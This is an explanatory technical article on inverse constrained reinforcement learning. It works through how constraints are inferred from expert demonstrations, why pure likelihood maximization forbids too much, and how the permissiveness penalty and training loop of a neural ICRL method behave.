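# Regularizing Neural Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning Toward the Least Restrictive Constraint

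## Inferring a constraint from what an expert does

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what an expert treats as forbidden. They use demonstrations, which are recordings of the expert at work, and a known reward, which is a numerical measure of what the expert was trying to achieve. The expert may be a person guiding a robot arm around a set of cups, a driver, or another trained program. Designers want these methods because it is often easy to write down a task's goal ("get there quickly") but hard to write down everything a competent person would refuse to do on the way.

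Demonstrations alone do not determine the constraint. A constraint that forbids everything the expert did not do fits every demonstration, but it is of little use to a robot with a slightly different task. When a neural network represents the constraint, one remedy is to add a term to the training objective that favours constraints that permit more behaviour. The strength of that term affects which behaviours the learned constraint wrongly forbids or permits.

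*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021; cited in later work as Malik and colleagues) illustrates the problem with a cartoon. Two bridges lead to a goal, and an agent earns more reward the faster it arrives. In the real world, a lion occupies the lower, shorter bridge. The expert knows this and takes the upper one. The simulator used to train the agent has no lion, so the agent learns to take the lower bridge and would run into the lion in the real world. An observer can infer the missing constraint from the expert's route. The expert gave up reward by taking the longer way, and the simplest explanation is that something rules out the lower bridge, even if the observer doesn't know what it is.

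### Rewards, costs and budgets

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task of repeated choices. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, and a transition rule p(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. It also has a reward r(s, a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a horizon T, the number of steps in a run. In the cartoon, the state is the agent's position and the actions are steps in different directions.

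A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory τ is one complete run, s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

r(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)

Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, J(π).

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s, a) and a budget α ≥ 0. Write Jᶜ(π) for the expected discounted sum of costs under policy π. The task is then to

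maximize J(π) subject to Jᶜ(π) ≤ α.

The budget determines whether the constraint is hard or soft. Suppose stepping onto the lower bridge has a cost of 1, an agent can do so at most once per run, and there is no discounting. A budget of 0.1 then gives a soft constraint, which lets a policy cross the lower bridge in one run out of ten, while a budget of 0 gives a hard constraint, which forbids crossing it in any run. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) place the boundary between hard and soft slightly more generally, at the lowest cost any trajectory can incur, which earlier work commonly sets to zero.

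Anwar and colleagues consider only hard constraints, reasoning that safety rules and physical limits are usually hard. Their training procedure still uses a very small positive budget, because their learned cost never reaches exactly zero and so no policy would satisfy a budget of zero. A hard constraint is a set of state-action pairs that a policy may never enter. The *true constraint* is the set of pairs that the expert avoids because they are forbidden. In an experiment, the evaluator knows this set, but the learner has no access to it.

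### Why the reward has to be known

In the inverse problem, the learner has the demonstrations and a *nominal environment*, which is the simulator with the known reward and no constraint, and must recover the true constraint. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives the example of a car. A generic model of a car might allow speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road, in a particular car, the law limits speed to 100 km/h and the engine limits acceleration to 4 m/s². The demonstrations will stay within both limits, and the method treats the legal limit and the mechanical one alike.

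Fixing the reward in advance is a strong assumption, made because a detour has two possible explanations: either something forbids the short way, or the expert finds it unpleasant and would take it if the saving were large enough. Demonstrations from a single task fit both explanations. Liu and colleagues show with a small calculation that the difference matters when the task changes, and the same reasoning applies to the bridges. If the lower route earns 10 and the upper route 9, an expert who always takes the upper one could be obeying a prohibition on the lower bridge or avoiding a penalty of 1.5 for using it, which brings the lower route down to 8.5. If the task then changes so that the upper route earns only 8, an agent that has learned the prohibition still takes the upper bridge, but an agent that has learned the penalty takes the lower one, where the lion is, because 8.5 is more than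 8.

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, defend the assumption for robotics, where the reward often just favors the shortest path or time. Designers can sometimes measure the reward, too. In one experiment, Scobee and Sastry learned a reward from people walking across an empty floor, then used that reward to detect an obstacle from how people walked once it was there.

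Most recent work still assumes that the reward is known. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) poses the problem with observable rewards and unobserved costs. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) also assumes a known reward in its main formulation, and lists this as a limitation of the method.

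It is a limitation because the learner mistakes any motive missing from the reward for a constraint. If the expert prefers the upper bridge for the view, the learner will conclude that the lower one is off limits. Yang and Sibai (2025) make the same point in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, where a known reference controller replaces the reward. When the expert departs from that controller for reasons other than safety, their method classifies the avoided states as unsafe, so the learned constraint is more conservative than the true one.

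### How a detour becomes evidence

Experts are not perfect, and one long walk might be a lapse. To weigh the evidence, most of these methods use the maximum-entropy model, which Scobee and Sastry adapted from work on inferring rewards. The model gives every permitted trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its return, and every forbidden trajectory a probability of zero:

P(τ) = exp(β r(τ)) / Z if the constraint permits τ, and P(τ) = 0 otherwise.

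Z is the sum of exp(β r(τ)) over all permitted trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Forbidding a trajectory removes its term from Z, which raises the probability of every trajectory that is still permitted.

The number β ≥ 0 describes how closely the expert pursues the reward. At β = 0 the expert picks among permitted trajectories at random, and as β grows the expert approaches a perfect optimizer. Suppose the only trajectories are the two routes, worth 10 over the lower bridge and 9 over the upper. If neither bridge is forbidden, the expert takes the upper one with probability 0.5 at β = 0, about 0.27 at β = 1, and about 0.007 at β = 5. If the lower bridge is forbidden, the probability is 1 for every β. Ten demonstrations that all use the upper bridge therefore have a probability of about two in a million at β = 1 if neither bridge is forbidden, and of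 1 if the lower one is.

A trajectory's absence from the recordings is little evidence of a constraint unless a reward-seeking expert would probably have taken it. By the same arithmetic, a third, roundabout route worth 5 would have a probability of about 0.005 at β = 1 with everything open, so we would expect ten recordings to omit it.

The model's formula is exact only when each action has a single possible outcome, as both Scobee and Sastry and Anwar and colleagues acknowledge. Liu and colleagues describe variants for environments where outcomes are random. The demonstrations must also contain no violations of the constraint. If even one recording shows the expert crossing the lower bridge, any constraint that forbids the crossing gives that recording a probability of zero, and the method must discard that constraint however many other recordings support it.

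### The alternating loop

A realistic task has too many trajectories to list, so ICRL methods usually train an agent to find the suspicious ones. They alternate between two steps. The first trains a policy, called the *learner's policy*, to earn as much reward as it can in the nominal environment under the current constraint. The second compares the learner's trajectories with the expert's and makes the constraint stricter where the learner goes and the expert does not. The two steps repeat until the learner behaves like the expert.

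In the bridge example, the loop needs only one adjustment. With no constraint yet, the learner takes the lower bridge. The expert never does, so the second step marks that route as forbidden. After retraining, the learner takes the upper bridge and its runs match the demonstrations, so there is nothing left to adjust. Liu and colleagues illustrate a grid-world case that takes more rounds. Each time the method forbids one shortcut, the learner finds the next best one, which the method also forbids after comparing the learner's behavior with the expert's.

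The second step is harder than it sounds. In *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, Peng and Billard (2024) treat a run that earns more than the demonstration as one that has probably broken the hidden constraint, but they note that nobody knows at which state. The learner's run includes the path down to the lower bridge, the bridge itself, and the path away on the far side. The lion is on the bridge, but the expert visits none of the three, so the demonstration doesn't show which one is dangerous.

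The loop has another drawback when no faithful simulator exists, because a learner that explores in the real world may break the constraint while learning it. Zhang and colleagues avoid this exploration by fitting a model of the dynamics to recordings of the expert. They perturb the expert's actions inside that model and keep the runs whose predicted return beats the expert's. They prove that every such run must break the constraint at some step if the expert is globally optimal and the dynamics and future values are exact. In practice they learn the dynamics and values from data, so they treat a higher return as a soft sign of a violation. As with the bridges, they take reward that the expert passed up as evidence of a prohibition.

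### Two ways to get the constraint wrong

A *spurious prohibition* is a state-action pair that the true constraint permits and the learned one forbids. In the bridge example, the learned constraint probably forbids the safe path down to the lower bridge, because the learner took that path and the expert did not. An agent that later has to fetch something from that bank would then fail to do so or take a needlessly long route.

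A *missed prohibition* is a pair that the true constraint forbids and the learned one permits. If the learned constraint leaves the lower bridge open, the agent meets the lion. Other missed prohibitions are less harmful on the task at hand. In a grid world that Scobee and Sastry built, the true constraint forbade a diagonal move up and to the left. Their algorithm did not infer this prohibition because the goal lay to the right, so hardly any agent would have made the move even if it were allowed. The omission could still hurt an agent that used the same constraint on a task with its goal on the left.

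One result can contain both errors. Scobee and Sastry recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. From these recordings, their algorithm found the obstacle's centre but missed some of its other cells and marked three spurious ones. They note that loosening the stopping rule to catch the missed cells could also have added more spurious ones.

Published error rates need careful reading because papers define "false positive" differently. Scobee and Sastry use the term for a spurious prohibition, meaning a constraint that their algorithm selects but the true system lacks. In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) apply the same definition to soft constraints, but count a false positive only when the learned probability exceeds the true one by more than a set threshold. In both of their papers, Peng and Billard train a classifier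 in which "positive" means permitted, so a false positive would be a forbidden state classified as permitted, which is a missed prohibition. But when they report precision and recall in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning*, they treat forbidden states as the positive class, so missed prohibitions lower recall and spurious ones lower precision.

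## Why likelihood alone forbids too much, and what "least restrictive" can mean

A learner that only maximizes the likelihood of the demonstrations will fill its constraint with spurious prohibitions. The proof takes a few lines. Let C be a constraint that permits all N demonstrations, and let Z(C) be the maximum-entropy model's normalizing sum under C. The demonstrations τ₁, …, τ_N then have probability

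P(τ₁, …, τ_N | C) = exp(β r(τ₁)) × … × exp(β r(τ_N)) / Z(C)ᴺ

If we also forbid a trajectory that C permits but nobody demonstrated, the numerator stays the same because it contains only demonstrated trajectories. The denominator loses a positive term, so the probability of the demonstrations goes up, no matter how poor the forbidden trajectory's return is. Forbidding another undemonstrated trajectory raises the probability again, and this continues until only the demonstrated trajectories are left.

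Constraints forbid state-action pairs rather than whole trajectories, but the same argument applies. Forbidding a pair that no demonstration uses removes every trajectory through it. The likelihood rises if any of those trajectories was still permitted and otherwise doesn't change. Scobee and Sastry conclude that if the learner may choose any set of pairs, the best choice is always to forbid every pair missing from the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues call this a trivial solution.

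The problem remains when outcomes are random. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) assumes the expert tolerates some small chance of landing in a dangerous state, and infers both that tolerance and which states are dangerous. Lowering the tolerance never lowers the likelihood as long as it rules out no demonstration. The algorithm therefore sets each tolerance as low as the demonstrations allow without leaving the agent in a state with no legal action.

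### Five routes and a price

Suppose five routes, A to E, lead to a goal. With nothing forbidden, the maximum-entropy model gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Only A is truly forbidden. The expert makes ten runs and uses only B and C. An expert who avoids only A takes B or C with probability 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, so all ten runs would miss D and E by chance about 5.6% of the time.

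*Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for how much each added prohibition raises the log-probability of a demonstration. Let Φ be the probability that an agent following the current model would break the proposed prohibition at some point in a run. Adding the prohibition multiplies Z by 1 − Φ, so the log-probability of each demonstration rises by −log(1 − Φ), measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

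Forbidding A removes 0.40 of the probability and raises the log-likelihood by 0.511 nats per demonstration. Forbidding D, which holds 0.10 of the remaining 0.60, adds another 0.182 nats, and then forbidding E, which holds 0.05 of the remaining 0.50, adds 0.105. Maximizing likelihood therefore forbids D and E as well as A, even though D and E are harmless routes.

One repair is to charge a fixed price for each prohibition and to forbid only what earns more than it costs. The result depends on the price:

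| Price per prohibition, in nats per demonstration | Routes forbidden | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.105 | A, D, E | D and E are spurious |
| 0.105 to 0.182 | A, D | D is spurious |
| 0.182 to 0.511 | A | None |
| Above 0.511 | None | A is missed |

The penalty sets how unlikely a route's absence from the demonstrations must be before the learner forbids it. If a route is open and has probability Φ, the chance that N runs all miss it is (1 − Φ)ᴺ, and forbidding it raises the total log-likelihood by minus the logarithm of that chance. With ten demonstrations and a penalty of 0.3, this gain must exceed 10 × 0.3 = 3, so the learner forbids a route only if its absence had less than a 5% chance of occurring by luck (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). With every route open, the absence of A had a 0.6% chance, so the learner forbids A. Once A was closed, the absence of D had a 16% chance, so the learner leaves D open.

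A penalty of 0.3 is right here only because D is permitted. Suppose the expert had been avoiding both A and D. Ten runs on B and C would then be less of a coincidence, with a probability of about 35%, and the learner would see the same data. With a penalty of 0.3, it would miss the prohibition on D. No penalty is right in both cases, so choosing one means deciding in advance how strong the evidence for a prohibition must be.

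The effect of the size penalty also depends on the formula it appears in. Liu and colleagues write the objective as the logarithm of the probability that the constraint removes, minus a penalty proportional to the constraint's size. For constraints of equal size, this gives the same ranking as the likelihood. But an empty constraint removes nothing, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so this objective always favors forbidding something when possible, however large the penalty.

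### Adding one prohibition at a time

Scobee and Sastry considered a charge on size and set it aside because of the number of combinations. Their test grid has 81 states and eight moves. Even if each prohibition covers one whole state or one move everywhere, that makes 2⁸⁹ possible constraints, about 6 × 10²⁶. They use a greedy algorithm instead, which picks the best single prohibition, then the best one to add to it, and so on:

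1. Start with no prohibitions and a list of candidates. Each candidate forbids one state, one action, or one feature of the environment, such as a coloured patch of floor.
2. Compute how an agent following the maximum-entropy model would behave under the current constraint. For each candidate, find the share of runs that would touch it at least once.
3. Discard every candidate that a demonstration touches, and pick the one with the largest share from the rest.
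4. Measure how much closer this candidate would bring the model's predictions to the demonstrations. If the improvement is no larger than a set threshold, stop without adding the candidate. Otherwise add it and return to step 2.

The share in step 2 is Φ from the formula above. It counts a run once even if the run crosses a state five times. The measure in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how often each trajectory occurs in the demonstrations with the probability the model assigns it. Scobee and Sastry prefer it to the raw probability of the demonstrations because the raw probability also depends on the number of demonstrations.

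The frequencies in the demonstrations don't change as the constraint grows, so the fall in KL divergence is exactly −log(1 − Φ), the gain per demonstration. The stopping threshold is therefore equivalent to a fixed penalty on each prohibition. On the five routes, a threshold of 0.3 makes the algorithm forbid A and then stop. Scobee and Sastry used 0.1 in their experiments, so a candidate must rule out more than 9.5% of the model's runs. With the ten demonstrations above, the algorithm would also forbid D and, narrowly, E at that threshold.

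Picking one prohibition at a time can miss a better combination, but after i steps the algorithm has still removed at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best i candidates could remove together. This minimum is 75% after two steps, 70% after three, and never below about 63%. The guarantee covers only how well the prohibitions fit the demonstrations, not whether they are true.

Scobee and Sastry measured the share of selected constraints that were spurious, averaging over ten independent sets of demonstrations at each setting. They plot the rates and describe only the trends in words. Spurious constraints were more common at lower thresholds and less common with more demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could match the demonstrations closely even though many of its constraints were false. As we would expect from the proof at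 the start of this section, a good fit does not show that a constraint is correct.

*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* tests a different method on the same grid. The method learns a penalty for each state, action and feature and converts it into a probability of being forbidden. The experimenters had to choose a cut-off for that probability, which involved the same trade-off between forbidding too much and forbidding too little. They judged 0.6 best overall. Cut-offs above 0.7 reduced spurious constraints further but worsened the match to the demonstrations, because the method then forbade too few states.

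McPherson and colleagues show what happens when a greedy search runs too long. They gave their algorithm 100 simulated demonstrations on a grid where moves sometimes slip. The gain in likelihood dropped off after the fourth constraint. The fifth was still true, but the sixth was spurious and lay on the edge of the area the demonstrations covered. The algorithm missed true constraints outside that area.

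### Four measures of "least"

Penalizing prohibitions requires a measure of how much a constraint forbids. The simplest is the number of forbidden state-action pairs, or their volume in continuous spaces. Another option is to penalize only prohibitions on behaviour that the expert or the learner shows, as Anwar and colleagues do by computing their neural penalty on expert and learner trajectories alone. Finally, one can measure how much the constraint lowers the best return an agent can achieve.

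These measures can disagree even when every candidate constraint fits the demonstrations equally well. Suppose a warehouse delivery has only two routes, a shortcut and a detour, and the expert always takes the detour. The shortcut runs through a hall, a doorway, a walkway and a ramp. Forbidding any one of the four closes the shortcut, so all four constraints give the demonstrations the same likelihood. The software divides the floor into cells of unequal size, and the learner's latest run still used the shortcut.

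| Place forbidden | Cells | Area | Learner's steps inside it | Extra distance on other deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1 | 30 m² | 6 | 12 m |
| Doorway | 4 | 2 m² | 2 | 15 m |
| Walkway | 3 | 6 m² | 1 | 9 m |
| Ramp | 2 | 10 m² | 3 | 0 m |

Forbidding the hall rules out the fewest cells, and forbidding the doorway rules out the smallest area. If we penalize visited steps, we should forbid the walkway, which the route crosses in a single step. If we want to lose the least reward on other deliveries, we should forbid the ramp, which none of them uses.

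The count depends on how we draw the cells. If we divide the hall into cells of 1 m², forbidding it takes 30 prohibitions and the ramp becomes the smallest constraint. If every cell in the warehouse is 0.5 m², the doorway is the smallest, with four prohibitions. One reason to use equal cells is that counting them gives the same ranking as area. Another comes from Stocking and colleagues, who divide the angles and speeds of a pendulum into 100 equal cells. They warn that a larger region can "explain away" more of the expert's odd behaviour, so regions of different sizes are hard to compare.

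Finer cells also weaken the evidence for each prohibition. If route A in the five-route example is divided into four lanes, each with a probability of 0.10, forbidding all four still gains 0.511 nats but takes four prohibitions instead of one. A penalty of 0.3 per prohibition, which recovered the true constraint before, now allows every lane. Any penalty low enough to forbid the four lanes also forbids D, because adding D gains 0.182 nats for a single prohibition. No penalty therefore gives the right answer, even though the expert and the danger are unchanged.

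Volume avoids this problem but depends on the choice of coordinates. For a vehicle that can reach 10 m/s, a ban on speeds above 8 m/s covers 20% of the range of speeds but 36% of the range of kinetic energies, because energy grows with the square of speed.

A penalty that counts only visited behaviour does not discourage constraints on places that neither the expert nor the learner enters. Once the learner has stopped using D and E, the spurious prohibitions on them add nothing to the penalty. Anwar and colleagues' description of their penalty as encouraging the smallest number of constraints therefore holds only for the parts of the environment that the expert or the learner visits.

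Lost reward is closest to what a user cares about, but on the original task it often doesn't distinguish between constraints. If the expert is a perfect optimizer, any constraint that explains the demonstrations makes the expert's return the best available, so all such constraints lose the same reward. Similarly, in the five-route example, B is the best route left once A is closed, and forbidding D and E as well does not lower the best return. To compare constraints by lost reward, the designer has to specify other tasks, as in the last column of the warehouse table.

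### Constraints that leave no trace

The case for the least restrictive constraint is that some positive evidence supports each of its prohibitions. Without a preference for it, a method may treat rare behavior as forbidden. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* makes this criticism of an earlier method, which adjusts the reward according to how often an action appears in the demonstrations, and predicts that the method would find many constraints that aren't real.

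But true constraints need not be small. People who write safety rules often close a whole area because a simple rule is easier to follow, and no demonstration can probe the inside of a solid obstacle. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) prove a limit on what demonstrations can reveal in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. Like Zhang and colleagues, they infer that any feasible trajectory that performs the task better than the expert's must be unsafe somewhere. To prove that a particular state is unsafe, they need such a trajectory in which every other state is known to be safe. No such trajectory exists for a state deep inside an obstacle, because the agent would have to cross other unsafe states to reach it. Only states within one step of the obstacle's edge can be learned with certainty. For a square obstacle 10 m wide and an agent that moves at most 0.5 m per step, that is at most 19%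 of the area.

The smallest constraint that keeps an agent out of such an obstacle is a thin fence around the edge. Ranking constraints by count or volume therefore favours the fence over the solid block, which is the true constraint. Chou and colleagues allow the designer to rank constraints by any "energy" function, and in their experiments they penalize differences between neighbouring cells. This penalty favours regions with short boundaries, and so a solid block over a hollow one. With it they recovered a U-shaped obstacle without error in a simple two-dimensional simulation. The energy function worked because it suited the obstacle, but the method gives no guidance on which function to use, as Scobee and Sastry object.

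Some prohibitions cannot be identified from demonstrations, even at the edge. In another example, Chou and colleagues hid a U-shaped unsafe region in a 5-by-5 grid. Before any demonstrations, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible unsafe sets. Four safe demonstrations cut this to 256, and reasoning about the shorter paths that the expert had passed up cut it to three. Two cells remained in doubt, and no further task of this kind could settle them, because every path that was shorter than a demonstration and entered one of them also entered the other or crossed some other unsafe cell. At least one of the two had to be unsafe. In fact both were, so a rule that prefers the fewest unsafe cells would have wrongly marked one of them safe.

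*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* leaves missed prohibitions out of its evaluation. It argues that if some blocked cells lie in a corner that no sensible path approaches, the demonstrations provide no information about them, and a method that looks for a minimal constraint will omit them. It concludes that the rate of missed prohibitions is not a meaningful metric. This argument excuses the method for missing those cells, but an evaluation that counts only spurious prohibitions gives a perfect score to a learner that forbids nothing.

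A better defence of minimality is that such omissions do no harm while the reward stays the same. If the expert had no incentive to enter the corner, the learner won't have one either. This defence works when the learner has the same task, starting points and abilities as the expert, and when no high-reward path includes the missed pair.

A stopping threshold does not guarantee that last condition. At a threshold of 0.1, the greedy algorithm can leave out a true prohibition that would rule out as much as 9.5% of runs under the model. Suppose there are twelve routes, and the model gives the one with the highest reward a probability of 0.09 and splits the rest equally among the other eleven. The highest-reward route is truly forbidden, and 100 demonstrations cover all the others. Forbidding it would gain only 0.094 nats per demonstration, so the algorithm stops with an empty constraint. An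 agent as imprecise as the expert model would break the rule in 9% of its runs, but an agent trained to maximize the reward would break it every time. The omission is dangerous here under the original reward because the learner maximizes that reward more strictly than the expert did.

The reply also fails when the task changes, as with the diagonal move that Scobee and Sastry's algorithm left open. A fence around an obstacle doesn't help a robot that starts inside the fence or can jump over it. Demonstrations from several tasks would expose some of these omissions in advance. In other applications, the goal is to learn the constraint itself. Stocking and colleagues hope to use recordings of how a patient with back pain moves to infer which joints limit the patient. If the method misses a limitation, the diagnosis contains an error, even if that limitation would never affect the recorded movements.

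The same defence can also be used to excuse spurious prohibitions. In the five-route example, an agent that wrongly avoids D and E still takes B and loses no reward, because B is better than either. But if B and C later close, an agent with the smaller constraint takes D, while one that has learned to avoid everything unseen has no route left. Transfer experiments, which reuse a learned constraint on a new task or with a different agent, can reveal this failure.

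## The feasibility network and the penalty on prohibitions

Scobee and Sastry's greedy algorithm scores candidate prohibitions one at a time, so it needs a list of candidates. Anwar and colleagues test their method on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with 113 state dimensions and 8 action dimensions. Cutting each dimension in half would give 2¹²¹ cells, or about 3 × 10³⁶. Anwar and colleagues replace the list with a neural network. They also estimate the probabilities from sample runs, so they don't need a formula for the environment's transitions.

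### From a rule to a number

In the maximum-entropy model, an indicator marks each trajectory as permitted (1) or forbidden (0). Gradient-based training requires a smoother function, so the network computes a raw score x for each state-action pair and passes it through a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The result is the *feasibility function* φ(s, a), which Anwar and colleagues write as ζ. A score of 0 gives φ = 0.5, 4.6 gives 0.99 (almost certainly permitted), and −4.6 gives 0.01.

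A trajectory obeys a hard constraint only if every step does, so the feasibility of a trajectory is the product over its steps:

φ(τ) = φ(s₁, a₁) × … × φ(s_T, a_T)

A single step scored near 0 brings the whole product near 0, even if every other step is scored near 1. Multiplying the scores also requires that each step can be judged without knowing the earlier ones. The network can therefore learn a speed limit, but it can't learn "cross the bridge at most twice" unless the state includes a count of crossings.

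With φ(τ) in place of the indicator, the model gives each trajectory the probability

P(τ) = exp(β r(τ)) φ(τ) / Z

where Z is now the sum of exp(β r(τ)) φ(τ) over all trajectories.

### The gradient

The average log-likelihood of N demonstrations is

L = (1/N) Σᵢ (β r(τᵢ) + log φ(τᵢ)) − log Z

To train the network, we need the gradient of L with respect to the network's weights. The rewards don't depend on the weights, so they drop out of the first term and leave the mean of ∇log φ(τ) over the demonstrations. For the second term, we use the identity ∇φ = φ ∇log φ:

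∇log Z = (1/Z) Σ exp(β r(τ)) ∇φ(τ) = Σ P(τ) ∇log φ(τ)

This is the mean of ∇log φ(τ) over runs of an agent that follows the model. In practice, M runs of the learner's policy stand in for that agent, which gives

∇L ≈ (mean of ∇log φ(τ) over expert runs) − (mean of ∇log φ(τ) over learner runs)

The logarithm turns the product over steps into a sum, so we can examine each state-action pair separately. Suppose φ is a table in which every pair has its own score x. If the expert visits a pair n_E times per run on average and the learner visits it n_L times, the derivative of L with respect to x is (n_E − n_L)(1 − φ). Gradient ascent therefore raises φ for pairs the expert visits more often than the learner and lowers it for pairs the learner visits more often.

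In the two-bridge example, suppose φ starts at 0.5 everywhere and the learner always uses the lower bridge. One step of gradient ascent with a learning rate of 1 raises φ to 0.62 on the upper bridge and lowers it to 0.38 on the lower bridge and the harmless path down to it. At the starting point, which the expert and the learner both visit, the two gradient terms cancel and φ stays at 0.5.

On their poster for the paper, Anwar and colleagues loosely describe the objective as trying to match the average soft cost of the expert and the learner. Later work keeps the same scheme. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the constraint update as gradient ascent on this log-likelihood, with an estimate of Z that depends on the current policy.

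### The penalty as published

Anwar and colleagues add a second term to the objective, the *permissiveness penalty*:

R = −δ Σ |1 − φ(τ)|, with 0 ≤ δ < 1

The sum covers the expert's trajectories and those sampled from the learner. Training maximizes L + R, so every trajectory with φ(τ) below 1 incurs a penalty weighted by δ. The absolute value makes no difference, since φ(τ) is always below 1.

The regularization term has two stated purposes. The first is to limit overfitting, since a neural network can fit the demonstrations too closely when data is limited. The second is to reward values near 1, which pushes the network toward the smallest number of constraints that best explain the expert's behavior.

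The formula does not quite have the effect described in the second reason. If φ took only the values 0 and 1, R would be −δ times the number of sampled runs that break the learned constraint. A run with one forbidden step would add as much to the penalty as a run with 500. In the warehouse example, the penalty would be the same for closing the hall, the doorway, the walkway or the ramp, and closing all four would not increase it. The penalty discourages the network from forbidding a sampled run, but once it has forbidden one, further prohibitions along that run add no penalty.

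The published formula also averages over runs in L but sums over them in R, so the same δ gives a larger penalty when there are more runs. Anwar and colleagues list one expert run for a small grid world, 10 for a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, and 45 for Ant, with δ at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Under the formula as published, the largest possible penalty on the expert runs alone would be 0.5, 5 and 27.

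Using a sum in R rather than averages can reverse the direction of training. The gradient of R is δ Σ φ(τ) ∇log φ(τ). Just after a policy step, the coefficient of ∇log φ(τ) in the total gradient is −1/M + δ φ(τ) for each learner run. With ten learner runs and δ = 0.5, this is positive whenever φ(τ) exceeds 0.2, so the update makes the run more permitted even if the expert never does anything like it. If R were an average over the learner's runs plus a separate average over the expert's, the coefficient would be −(1 − δ φ(τ))/M, which is negative for every δ below 1. The published range for δ makes more sense if R uses averages.

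The paper does not make clear which version its experiments used. Its algorithm listing shows the network being updated with the likelihood gradient, but not how the penalty enters. Anyone reusing a published δ should first check the loss function in the released code, in particular whether it applies the penalty per step or per trajectory and whether it sums or averages.

### One full iteration

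Each iteration starts with the policy step. The network is fixed, 1 − φ serves as the cost, and the learner looks for a policy with high reward whose expected cost stays within the budget α. A Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 turns the budget into a price:

minimize over λ, maximize over π: J(π) + H(π)/β − λ (E(1 − φ) − α)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. If we apply the cost at each step, then for a fixed λ the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward r(s, a) − λ(1 − φ(s, a)), plus the entropy bonus. Anwar and colleagues train the policy with proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. λ rises when the cost exceeds the budget and falls when the cost is below it. Liu and colleagues note that this kind of constrained problem is not convex, but that its Lagrange dual has no duality gap,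 which justifies solving the penalized version.

The experimental settings differ from the theory in two places. The paper specifies a very small positive budget, but its table of settings lists 0.0 for every experiment, and with a budget of exactly zero λ can only rise. The same table sets the entropy weight 1/β to zero, although the derivation relies on entropy to make the learner follow the maximum-entropy model. Without this entropy bonus, the learner has less incentive to try second-best routes than the model assumes. The likelihood gradient then lowers φ mainly on the most rewarding routes, where a detour is the best evidence of a prohibition.

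Even with the entropy term, the policy step does not reproduce P(τ) exactly, because the paper's proof uses a separate λ for each trajectory and the training objective has only one. With a trajectory cost of 1 − φ(τ), the best policy multiplies exp(β r(τ)) by exp(−βλ(1 − φ(τ))), whereas the gradient formula multiplies it by φ(τ). For a trajectory with φ(τ) = 0.5, and with β = 1 and λ = 10, the two factors are about 0.007 and 0.5, so the learner avoids doubtful trajectories much more strictly than the formula implies. The mismatch disappears only when φ is close to 0 or 1 and λ is large.

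The constraint step comes next. Retraining the policy is slow, so Anwar and colleagues update the network up to ten times for each policy step. After the first update, the learner's runs come from a policy trained on an outdated network. To correct for this, they weight each learner step by

ω(s, a) = φ(s, a) / φ_old(s, a)

where φ_old is the network at the last policy step. If φ has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4 at some pair, the pair now counts half as much, because a retrained learner would presumably go there less. The weight also slows the fall of φ, since ω ∇log φ equals ∇φ/φ_old, which fades as φ approaches 0.

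This weight approximates the exact correction, which multiplies the ratios along the whole run and divides the product by its average over runs. If ten steps each have a ratio of 0.9, their product is 0.35, but the per-step formula still gives each step a weight of 0.9. Anwar and colleagues justify the approximation by using early stopping to keep the network close to its old version. After each update, they use a bound on the KL divergence in each direction to estimate how far the policy implied by the new network has moved from the old one. They end the constraint step when either estimate passes its threshold (10 for the forward divergence, 2.5 for the reverse). In a test on HalfCheetah, they found both the weights and early stopping important.

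The paper's forward bound on the KL divergence, 2 log ω̄, is wrong because it can be negative, while a KL divergence never is. Here ω̄ is the average over learner runs of ω(τ), the product of a run's step weights. If an update halves φ(τ) on every run, ω̄ is 0.5 and the bound is −1.39. Under the paper's model, the exact value is log ω̄ minus the average of log ω(τ), which is zero in this case because the runs' relative probabilities don't change. Constraint updates often lower φ on the learner's runs, and when they bring ω̄ below 1, the forward check cannot stop training. Only the reverse check, whose bound is valid, can then do so.

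Once the constraint step ends, the learner trains again under the new network and the next iteration begins.

### Where neither expert nor learner goes

The likelihood gradient and the penalty use only sampled trajectories. If φ were a table, a pair that neither the expert nor the learner visits would keep its initial value. In a network, pairs share weights, so training on visited pairs also changes φ at unvisited ones. Suppose there is a third bridge just downstream of the lion's. A network that takes map coordinates as input may well lower φ there too because the two bridges are close together, and no term in the objective depends on whether the lower value is correct.

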